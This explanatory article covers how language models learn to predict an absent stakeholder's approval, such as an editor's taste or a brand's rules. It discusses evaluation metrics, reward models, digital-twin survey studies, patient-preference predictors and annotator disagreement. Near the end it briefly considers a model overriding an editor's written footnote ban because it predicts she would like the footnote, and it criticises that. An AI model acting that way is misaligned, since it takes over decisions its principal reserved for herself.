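# How models are trained to predict an absent stakeholder's approval

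## Judging on behalf of someone who is not there

Organisations increasingly ask language models (AI systems that read and write text) to check whether work meets someone else's standard, such as a company's way of talking to customers, a magazine's house style, or the views of a forum's regulars on which posts belong there. The person or group whose approval counts is the absent stakeholder, so called because they do not look at each item when the model accepts or rejects it. The model therefore has to predict their verdict. Often the standard is one of taste, meaning that it holds because the stakeholder wants it, not because breaking it harms anyone.

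Brands are an obvious case. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on teams of AI agents that recommend products, defines a brand policy as a finite set of constraints on tone, vocabulary, factual claims and legal disclosures, so one list covers both taste and law. The paper also names standard datasets for measuring brand adherence as an open problem. Much of the measured evidence on predicting an absent stakeholder's approval comes from related areas such as content moderation and peer review. Publishers have begun testing models that write in their house style. In June 2025 the BBC announced a public trial of a model that rewrites partners' local news reports in BBC style (NewscastStudio, *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools*, 2025). That December Business Insider started a pilot in which a model writes short news stories in the outlet's style and an editor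 then edits them, according to a staff memo printed in *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025).

Online communities have this problem too. Wikipedia's volunteer editors judge model-written passages by the community's content policies, and *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) reports their complaints about a promotional tone and English expressions that Wikipedia articles do not normally contain. Companies that build a product on another firm's assistant also have this problem, because they write their instructions once and are absent when customers use the product. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, assumes by default that the business giving the instructions is not a live participant in the conversation.

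As an example, an imaginary magazine editor runs a small quarterly of essays and gets 1,000 submissions for each issue, far more than she can read. Her one-page guidelines for contributors limit essays to 3,000 words and rule out footnotes and addressing the reader as "you". She also dislikes essays that open with a dictionary definition and final paragraphs that draw a moral, but she has never written this down. A model screens every submission, and she reads only what it passes.

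### Taste and harm

Suppose the magazine also refuses any essay that could get a reader poisoned, and the model rejects a piece on foraging because it recommends a toxic mushroom. A mycologist can say whether the mushroom is toxic, and if the editor thinks otherwise, she is wrong. No expert can overrule her in the same way about the essay with a moral at the end. A critic might show that the ending is skilful, and a thousand subscribers might love it, but the essay still fails if she does not want it in her magazine, because the standard is her own verdict. The jurist Horatius Montanus discussed a similar case in a legal text of 1628. A lord tells his vassal to buy a particular house, and the vassal buys a far more valuable one for the same price. Montanus concluded that nobody can argue about whether the vassal has done his duty until they know how the lord feels about the purchase.

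So two stakeholders can give opposite verdicts on the same essay without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. In the stock example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty, Margaret says that they are not, and neither seems to have made an error. Philosophers still dispute how to explain this. "Tasty" may just mean "tasty to me" (contextualism), such a sentence may be true only relative to some taster (relativism), or there may be a fact about aubergines after all (realism). Developers of a screening model don't need to settle this dispute, but they do need to specify whose verdict the model predicts. Even a realist who thinks that one of two editors has better taste would presumably let each of them run her own magazine.

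Contract law in the United States has had to make this distinction because contracts often say that work must satisfy the buyer. *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (Posner, 1983) concerned the aluminium walls of an addition to a Chevrolet factory. The owner, General Motors, rejected the walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. The main contractor withheld $23,000 from the subcontractor that had installed them, and the subcontractor sued. Judge Posner applied a rule from an earlier Indiana case. A court asks whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied if the contract concerns commercial quality or mechanical usefulness, which other knowledgeable people can judge. If the contract concerns "personal aesthetics or fancy", the court asks only whether this buyer rejected the work in good faith. The good-faith test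 suits a portrait, because the person who commissions one wants it to "please him rather than a jury, even a jury of connoisseurs". The reasonable-buyer test applies to a steel plant manager who rejects pig iron because it is not pretty.

The dispute over the wall was about its appearance, and the contract had a clause making the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final. Posner nonetheless treated the wall more like the pig iron, because the clause came from a general-purpose form, the contract specified unpainted metal whose finish is usually uneven, and people do not usually build factories for their beauty. The subcontractor won, but Posner added that if the parties really had meant to let one representative's private taste decide, the rejection would have been proper even if unreasonable.

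Both halves of that rule matter for a model. The good-faith requirement matters because not every rejection is based on taste. If the editor has overspent her budget and turns down an essay while blaming its ending, a model that learns from the rejection will learn something false about endings. The factory wall shows that even a rule about how something looks or sounds may not depend on personal taste. Somebody has to decide whether the model should predict the approval of this editor or of a competent editor. The two predictions will often agree, but they will differ on the essays where her taste is unusual.

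AI companies make a related distinction in their rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no customer can override, from defaults such as tone and style, which customers can change. The hard rules mostly guard against serious harm, while the defaults may shift with context even when nobody states a preference. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's odd-looking instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, stated or not. Its example is an airline that forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody takes a remark about storms as a forecast of delays. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. A ban on footnotes is harmless, so the model should follow it even if the editor doesn't explain it.

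OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which trade-offs to make in questions of value. The company has ethics in mind, but the point seems even clearer for taste. A more capable model may draw better inferences from the same evidence about the editor, but without any evidence it cannot work out that she hates dictionary definitions.

### What she wrote, what she decided, what she would say

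The evidence about a stakeholder can conflict. Suppose the editor's written guide has a rule against addressing the reader as "you", but last spring she published an essay in which the author addresses a dead brother as "you" throughout. A model that applied the rule literally would reject the next such essay, while the precedent, meaning the earlier case and her decision on it, supports accepting it. If asked, she might say on reflection that she only meant to keep out essays that lecture the reader. That rule is narrower than the one she wrote, and it also explains the exception. OpenAI compares its own published rules to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the messy ones.

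In an example from Anthropic, a business tells its assistant to respond only in formal English and avoid casual language, and a customer then writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and not considered French speakers, or it may have wanted replies only in English. Claude is to consider what the business "would most plausibly want", and if the context does not help, it might answer formally in both languages. This requires predicting the stakeholder's considered view, and a model confident enough in its prediction could disregard what the stakeholder actually wrote. Anthropic warns against this too, telling Claude not to assume too much about what people "really" want and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine.

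A stakeholder's written instructions may leave things out, because people with a practised eye often cannot say in advance what they will object to. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with senior editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot on its articles. In an initial workshop, the editors clearly had an idea of the right tone but could not turn it into rules. In a second workshop, four editors each corrected three answers from a set of 20 that a prototype had given to real users, and they mostly discussed content and structure. The researchers then showed them four answers deliberately generated in the wrong style, including one for middle-school pupils and one with emojis. The editors reacted strongly. One could say only that "the tone is off somehow", but the discussion produced limits that nobody had managed to put into words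 before, such as not speaking to the reader directly and not using figurative language. The group finished with five values and twelve rules.

The evidence comes from a handful of people in one institution, and extreme examples may bring out the rules that matter least in close cases. Still, it suggests that our magazine editor would reveal more about her unwritten dislikes by reacting to a few bad essays than by filling in a questionnaire about style.

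### What a model can learn from

A model can learn an absent editor's standard in several ways. The simplest is to give it her written guide and have it apply the rules to each essay. Another is to train it on her past decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the difference, although the product is mainly for safety rules. A traditional classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) never sees the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read the policy with every item, so a customer can change the policy without retraining the model. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but few editors have made that many decisions, let alone recorded them.

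Records of past decisions also tend to be one-sided. Business Insider's model draws on stories selected from the archive, which contains what editors published but not the stories they rejected or their reasons for rejecting them.

Besides guides and precedents, the editor can supply ratings by scoring some essays or saying which of two she prefers. Someone can also give the model a persona, a description of her that it uses to answer as she would. Or the model can ask her questions, which takes her time but is the only one of these methods that can directly address the case in doubt.

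### Counting the mistakes

A screening model can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly block an essay that the editor would have approved, or wrongly pass one that she would have rejected. When a rejection is treated as the "positive" result, statisticians call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. Here are some invented counts for one issue of the magazine.

| | Editor would reject | Editor would approve | Total |
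|---|---|---|---|
| Model rejects | 740 | 40 (wrongly blocked) | 780 |
| Model passes | 60 (wrongly passed) | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the model's rejections that the editor agrees with, here 740 out of 780, or about 95%. Recall is the share of the essays she would reject that the model catches, here 740 out of 800, or 92.5%. Both figures are high even though the model rejected 40 of the 200 essays she would have wanted, or one in five. If we count approval as the positive result instead, the same model has a precision of 73% (160 out of 220) and a recall of 80% (160 out of 200). Readers should therefore check which outcome the researchers counted as positive when they report precision.

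The editor also notices one error more easily than the other. The 60 bad essays reach her and annoy her, but the 40 good ones never do. Unless she reads a sample of the rejected pile, she will think the model is too lenient, even though it rejects a fifth of the essays she would have liked.

Plain agreement is misleading for another reason. The model and the editor agree on 900 essays out of 1,000, but a model that rejected everything without reading it would agree with her on 800. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two judges reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

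kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the model rejects 78% of essays and the editor rejects 80%. If their verdicts were independent, both would reject 62.4% of the essays (0.78 × 0.80) and both would approve 4.4% (0.22 × 0.20), for a chance agreement of 66.8%. Their actual agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.70. The model that rejects everything gets 0, the level of chance, and full agreement gives 1. Researchers use the same measure for two human raters, and for one rater who judges the same items twice.

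### Comparisons and scores

People often find it easier to say which of two essays they prefer than to give either a mark out of ten. A judgement of this kind is a pairwise comparison, and a pile of them can train a reward model, which gives any text a score standing for how much a rater would like it. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, set it out for language models. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two essays, then

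P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the model scores essay A at 2.1 and essay B at 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that the editor will choose A three times out of four. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the editor's recorded choices more probable. If she chose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart, but if she chose B, which the model had given only a 25% chance, it pushes them much more strongly in the other direction.

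The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank the 1,000 submissions, but its ranking doesn't show which ones the editor would approve. Somebody has to set the cut-off using essays she has approved or rejected. The formula also assumes that preferences follow a single order. If an editor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit her preferences.

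Dong and colleagues describe the standard practice as pooling many raters' comparisons, often by majority vote, and training a model to give one score for everybody. A personal reward model also takes the rater's identity as input, so the same essay can score high for one editor and low for another. How much this could help depends partly on how often people differ. In one dataset that Dong and colleagues examined, five people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and at least one of them disagreed with the others on 49% of the comparisons. Some of that disagreement will be real difference in taste, and some will come from people who would have answered differently on another day. That inconsistency limits how well any model can predict a rater.

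## How much of one person's judgement can be predicted

Statisticians can split any mark that a rater gives into four parts. The item mean is the average mark that all raters give to the essay. Strictness is how far this rater's marks usually fall below other people's, or above them if she is generous. Personal taste is the rest of her settled view of this particular essay, such as the editor's dislike of a closing moral that most readers enjoy. Noise is whatever would change if she read the essay again on another day and had forgotten her first reading. The mark that rater p gives to item i on occasion t is then

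mark(p, i, t) = m(i) + s(p) + g(p, i) + e(p, i, t)

where m is the item mean, s is strictness (negative for a harsh marker), g is personal taste and e is noise.

Suppose the editor, her deputy and a subscriber each score three drafts from 1 to 10. Each invented figure below is one person's average score for a draft over many fresh readings, which cancels out the noise. The brackets show the item mean, strictness and personal taste, in that order.

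| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 3 (7 − 1 − 3) | 6 (5 − 1 + 2) | 6 (6 − 1 + 1) | 5 |
| Deputy | 9 (7 + 0 + 2) | 4 (5 + 0 − 1) | 5 (6 + 0 − 1) | 6 |
| Subscriber | 9 (7 + 1 + 1) | 5 (5 + 1 − 1) | 7 (6 + 1 + 0) | 7 |
| Item mean | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The overall average is 6 and the editor averages 5, so her strictness is −1. We would expect her to give draft A a 6 based only on draft A's average score and her strictness. She gives it 3 because it ends with a moral, so her personal taste for that draft is −3. If she reread it in a good mood and gave it 4, the extra point would be noise.

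A stakeholder's strictness is fairly easy to account for. It lowers all her marks by the same amount without changing how she ranks the drafts, so a handful of her decisions should be enough to adjust the cut-off. Personal taste, however, changes which drafts she prefers.

### High scores without any knowledge of the person

A model that predicts each draft's mean mark for everybody (7 for draft A, 5 for B and 6 for C) has an average error of 1.33 points over the nine marks. A common measure of accuracy divides the average error by the largest possible error, which is 9 points on this scale, and subtracts the result from 1. The model therefore scores 85%, although it contains no information about any of the three people.

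The model still scores 81% for the editor alone. But if she accepts any draft she would mark 6 or higher, the model gets two of her three verdicts wrong by accepting draft A and rejecting draft B.

Correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, can mislead in the same way. Across the three drafts, the item mean has a correlation of 1 with the subscriber's marks, 0.94 with the deputy's and −0.87 with the editor's. But it can't predict who will like a given draft more than the others do, because it predicts the same mark for all three people.

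The item mean can still be useful. It may be close to what a magazine wants if any competent editor's approval will do. It also works well for a magazine that wants this particular editor's approval if her taste is ordinary, as it would for the subscriber. But a high accuracy score doesn't show whether her taste is ordinary.

### The ceiling

Noise limits even a perfect model of the editor. Suppose that when she gets an essay she has forgotten, she repeats her earlier yes-or-no verdict 85% of the time. Assume that she has a stable view of every essay, that each verdict matches that view with the same probability q, and that her slips are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two verdicts on the same essay agree if both match her stable view or if both are slips, so

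q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85, which gives q = (1 + √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.92.

A model that had learned her stable view exactly would agree with her next verdict about 92% of the time. No predictor can do better, because under these assumptions her slips are unpredictable. A model can still do better than the 85% achieved by using her earlier verdict to predict her later one, because the earlier verdict may itself have been a slip.

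The figure of 92% is probably too high, since people tend to slip on close calls. Suppose instead that the editor never slips on 70% of essays and tosses a coin on the remaining 30%. She would still repeat herself 85% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5), but the best possible predictor would be right only 85% of the time. Any pattern between these extremes gives a ceiling between 85% and 92%. If she half remembers her first verdicts, she will repeat herself more often, and the calculation will overstate the ceiling. It could also understate the ceiling if she is harsher after a run of bad essays, because a model given the order of her reading could predict some of her slips.

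There is a similar ceiling for marks. Subtract the item mean from each mark, and what remains is the rater's deviation, made up of strictness, personal taste and noise. A perfect model would predict the first two. Its squared correlation with the actual deviations would be

(variance of the stable part) / (variance of the stable part + variance of the noise)

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The correlation between people's deviations on two separate occasions equals the same fraction, so researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking the same people the same questions twice.

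### What models recover from survey answers

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this split to language models that answer survey questions in place of specific people. They used four public datasets, the first two of which cover the same pool of Americans. For the first, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then gave each person's answers to a model and had it answer further questions as that person. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. For the second, which Ahn and colleagues call the Megastudy, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and put those studies' questions to their twins. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments,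 and the fourth, ANES, is a survey of American voters in the 2016 election.

In each dataset, the model was compared with a baseline that had no description of the person and predicted every answer from the average of the other participants' answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Share of the variance in deviations that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
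| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies a little between datasets, so it only makes sense to compare figures within a row.)

The item mean predicted better than the models in every comparison, but the models did capture a very small amount of information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Megastudy predictions so that each went to the wrong participant, the 4.4% in the last column fell to at most 0.036% in 10,000 attempts.

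People's deviations from the average answer were mostly stable on the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Participants had answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, which made it possible to separate stable differences from noise. Of the variance in deviations from item means, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. A model could therefore predict at most 61.2% of this variance, and the model's 5.3% is only about 9% of that ceiling.

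Personal taste, which Ahn and colleagues call the person-by-item signal, accounted for 54.8 of the stable part's 61.2 percentage points. The other 6.4 came from general strictness, or in a survey the habit of giving higher or lower answers than other people. The model recovered about a third of the strictness and about a tenth of the personal taste. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the personal taste rather than all of it, because those answers contained noise too.

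Even mood on the day seems to have mattered little. Only 1.3 points of the noise came from people answering generally higher or lower on one occasion than on the other, and the rest came from changes on particular questions.

### Richer personas and more training

In the Megastudy, telling the model more about the person helped, but not by much. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations. Fourteen demographic facts raised this to 2.2%, and the person's full survey record raised it to 4.4%. Newer models given the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%, and telling the model to reason step by step didn't beat 4.4% either. Among these models, the stronger ones were no better at telling people apart, but all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so a 2026 model might do better.

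The records contained more predictive information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that weights each piece of information and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting. It explained 9.0% of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, roughly two to three times as much as the language models. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression was trained on other participants' answers to the same question it was predicting. It could use, for example, a tendency for anxious people to give higher answers to question 12, while the language models had to infer such connections without those answers.

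Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, reduced how much personal taste the models recovered. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and Toubia and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned a smaller model on 500 people. Both models learned to vary their answers without matching them to the right people. In the Megastudy, the spread of the model's answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the personal taste it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, the personal taste recovered fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

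A model fine-tuned on 170 of the studies in SocSci210 explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on those studies, but only 0.7% on the 40 studies held out of training, where an untuned model explained 1.8%. These results come from only a few training runs, and none of them trained a separate scorer on one person's comparisons, as developers do with personal reward models.

Examples of a person's choices can be useful for training a model even when adding them to a prompt helps little. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether 20 examples of a respondent's moral choices would help a language model predict their other choices. Putting the examples in the prompt brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples contained useful information that the prompted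 models did not use.

### Surveys and editorial taste

These exact percentages almost certainly don't apply to our magazine editor. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 included whether people supported various government policies, how risky bicycles are and how probable it is that an imaginary woman works in a bank. Few people have a practised opinion on such things, whereas an editor has read thousands of essays, so her verdicts may be steadier than survey answers. They may also be less steady, because an essay gives her much more to react to than a one-line question does.

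The personas also differ from the information a magazine would have, because they described each person in general terms and contained no answers to the repeated questions. On the ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the model's predictions of personal taste accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions from outside that task, they accounted for only 0.4 points, although people's personal taste varied about as much. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personas lacked the relevant facts for those 29 questions or the model failed to use them. One plausible explanation is that knowing someone's party and ideology helps predict their views on policy but is little help in predicting their views on bicycles. If so, a profile of the editor's age, education and personality would be a poor guide to her views on closing morals,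 and her decisions on similar essays would be a much better one. The 58% from earlier answers doesn't show how well those decisions would predict her views, however, because the people in that study were answering the identical question again.

A screening model also has to estimate the average reaction to a new submission, because nobody has marked it yet. The survey baseline could use the item mean, since hundreds of people had already answered each question. Language models estimate averages fairly well. In the Megastudy, the average of the model's predictions for a question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer.

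How often a model agrees with our editor also depends on the mix of submissions. If most of the 1,000 are so weak that any competent editor would reject them, a model of the item mean will agree with her on most of the pile. Its mistakes will be concentrated among the good essays, where the verdict depends on her taste. Peng and colleagues found that their twins matched people less well on questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, which is a little discouraging because an editor's verdict is such an evaluation.

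### Why other studies look more favourable

Toubia and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion from the same people. Their twins' answers were 71.7% accurate, and participants who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the twins achieved 88% of human consistency.

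Even random guessing scores high on this measure. It was 59.2% accurate, or 72% of human consistency by the same division. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of human consistency, while the item mean, which uses no information about the individual, reached 92.6%. The twins had closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and human consistency, but the item mean would have closed more.

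Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in their 19 studies. Twins with a full record were 74.8% accurate, twins with only demographic facts 74.6%, and twins with an empty persona 73.4%. They also measured how well the twins reproduced the differences between people on each of 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20 for full records and 0.15 for demographics alone. Squaring 0.20 gives 4%, close to the 4.4% in the table above.

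They give an example of how the two measures can differ. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both people, while twins given full records might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

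The best-known favourable result comes from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these agents achieved 83% of human consistency on a large social survey with the interview alone, and 86% with survey answers as well. Agents with only demographic facts achieved 74%, so the interviews helped, but most of the score was achievable without them. These percentages are again ratios of accuracies. Park's study also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, because it correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions. In the table of drafts, the item mean scored a perfect 1 for the subscriber on this same calculation.

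Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are harder to attribute to the choice of measure. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions left out of the twins' data. Measuring across people, as Peng and colleagues did, they found correlations of up to 0.59. One model's accuracy rose from about 65% with an empty persona to 76% with the full record. However, only seven of the test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. The others dealt mostly with migration, housing, work, income and similar facts. A model given 700 answers about someone's household can often predict whether they own a car or draw a pension, but it can't predict their taste in endings the same way.

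Giving a model an editor's own writing may not help it predict the editor's judgement. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as the author would. The models did not consistently predict better with the posts than without any text, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. Predictions were best for people with middling scores and often stayed close to central values for people at the extremes. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are well behind current models, and personality is broader than taste in essays. Still, central values would be a bad guess for an editor with unusual taste.

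### When raters contradict themselves

How accurately one person's judgement can be predicted depends on how often that person gives the same judgement twice, and there is little evidence on this outside surveys. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings for language models. In one of them, PRISM, some people had by chance scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, with an average gap of 35. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with a standard friendly greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

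The researchers chose the 44 cases for their large gaps, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. The second dataset, PluriHarms, comes closer to providing a rate, but for judgements of harm rather than taste. It contained three pairs of differently worded prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. In 17% of the 281 comparisons where one person had rated both prompts in a pair for harmfulness, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

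Ghafouri and colleagues think the usual assumption, that a rater has a stable view and makes random slips, is often wrong. They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and another 14 to opinions formed on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. One person gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels are the researchers' own interpretations, and no one can really tell from two or three scores what a person was thinking.

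The evidence about the direction of slips is firmer. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If inconsistency is associated with leniency, slips may be more likely in one direction than the other, contrary to the assumption behind the 92% calculation. A tired editor might likewise err mostly towards accepting essays, or mostly towards rejecting them.

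A magazine could measure how often its editor makes the same decision twice by slipping old submissions back into the pile after a few months, without the writers' names. It would need a fairly large sample. With 50 essays, an observed agreement rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and halving that would take about 200 essays.

### Relatives, doctors and patients

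If a patient can no longer make decisions and has left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a review of 16 studies that tested how accurately surrogates predict these choices. The studies gave 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates a total of 151 hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke. Patients said whether they would want a treatment, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

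Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their wishes no better than those the law would have assigned. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, and several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives. No one knows how much of the remaining 32% could have been predicted, because the summary figures don't separate the surrogates' errors from patients changing their minds.

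Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. This is close to predicting the item mean, since the rule depends only on the scenario and gives the same answer for every patient. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave the surrogates no measurable advantage over the rule. Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.

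A deputy editor may be better placed to predict an editor's decisions than a spouse is to predict a patient's, because the deputy sees the editor accept and reject essays every week, while few couples have ever discussed dozens of resuscitation decisions. But familiarity with a person is evidently not enough, and a magazine that has a trusted colleague screen essays shouldn't assume that the colleague predicts the editor's decisions well.

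The rule inspired more ambitious proposals. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex, religion and similar traits tend to want. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of groups. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version that uses a language model fine-tuned on material from or about the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts and health records.

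Nobody appears to have tested the personalised version on real patients who had lost the capacity to decide. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, and the National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a system still in development. The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used conventional machine learning on survey answers from 1,811 older people in Switzerland who could still answer for themselves. Its best model predicted with 70.6% accuracy whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and all three of its models did better than the participants' partners. The abstract doesn't report how accurate it would be to always predict the most common answer. If about 70% of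 participants wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would have done just as well.

Earp and colleagues cite the interview-based agents as a further reason for optimism, because the agents predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. But agents given only demographic facts achieved much of that accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that a model can capture what is distinctive about one patient.

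Some critics of Earp and colleagues doubt that language models are accurate enough for clinical use, or point out that irrelevant changes to a prompt's wording can alter the answer. Others say that a prediction respects a patient only if it is based on the patient's own reasons, or that people don't show their real selves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives are also sensitive to wording, and that experiments are needed to find out whether relatives or models predict better. They concede that no experiment can fully settle this, since a patient who can't decide can't confirm the prediction. The best available substitutes are to test predictors on people who can still answer, and to question patients shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

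Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, raise a different objection, which would remain even if predictions became more accurate. They argue that an advance directive, a document in which people set out the treatment they want in case they later can't decide, is a choice as well as evidence of a preference, whereas even a very accurate prediction is only evidence. They would therefore put more effort into helping people write directives, while accepting that prediction may be useful when no directive exists. The argument also applies to the editor's written guide, though much less is at stake. When she bans footnotes, she is exercising her authority over the magazine. If a model overrides the ban because it predicts she would like a particular footnote, it makes a decision she had reserved for herself, even though she, unlike the patient, can be shown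 the essay and asked.

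## When the stakeholder is several people who disagree

More than one person usually speaks for a magazine or a brand. Suppose the editor now shares her decisions with her deputy and the publisher, and the three often disagree about borderline essays. Whoever trains a model on their verdicts should first find out why they disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes or a badly worded guide, and the model should not learn that as if it were taste.

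### Mistakes, vague rules and taste

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied people who label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Raters may disagree because someone misunderstood the task or did it badly, because the rules are vague, or because they hold different values. A majority vote treats all of these disagreements alike, but they need different responses. Mistakes call for better instructions and checking, vague rules need to be rewritten, and different values call for a discussion about whose view should count.

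Different causes of disagreement leave different traces in the data. A random slip will often disappear when the same person reads the essay again. A misunderstanding recurs, but only in one recognisable kind of case, as when the deputy wrongly thinks he should mark the covering letter too. Vague rules produce clusters of disagreement. If the guide bans jargon, and the editor counts "ontology" as jargon but the publisher doesn't, their disagreements will be concentrated in philosophical essays and will stop once the guide settles the point. Differences in taste remain even after a second reading and a clear rule. For example, the deputy may know that the editor rejects closing morals and still want to print them.

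Oesterling and colleagues look for these traces by fitting a small rulebook to each rater's labels. A language model records which features each text has, such as a mention of a weapon, and an algorithm finds combinations of features that predict when the rater will say "unsafe". Comparing two rulebooks shows where the raters differ. The researchers applied this to 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 123 people. Some raters marked a reply as unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions had not clearly covered. The method needs a list of features, so it would probably miss a dislike that nobody has put into words. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vagueness and values overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often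 means choosing between values.

Rewriting the rule is a more direct test. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies using three human coders and 13 language models. For one task with poor agreement, they wrote clearer definitions and had everyone relabel the same 100 texts. Agreement between the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. The three coders were the researchers, who had written the new rules and already seen the texts, so outsiders might have improved less.

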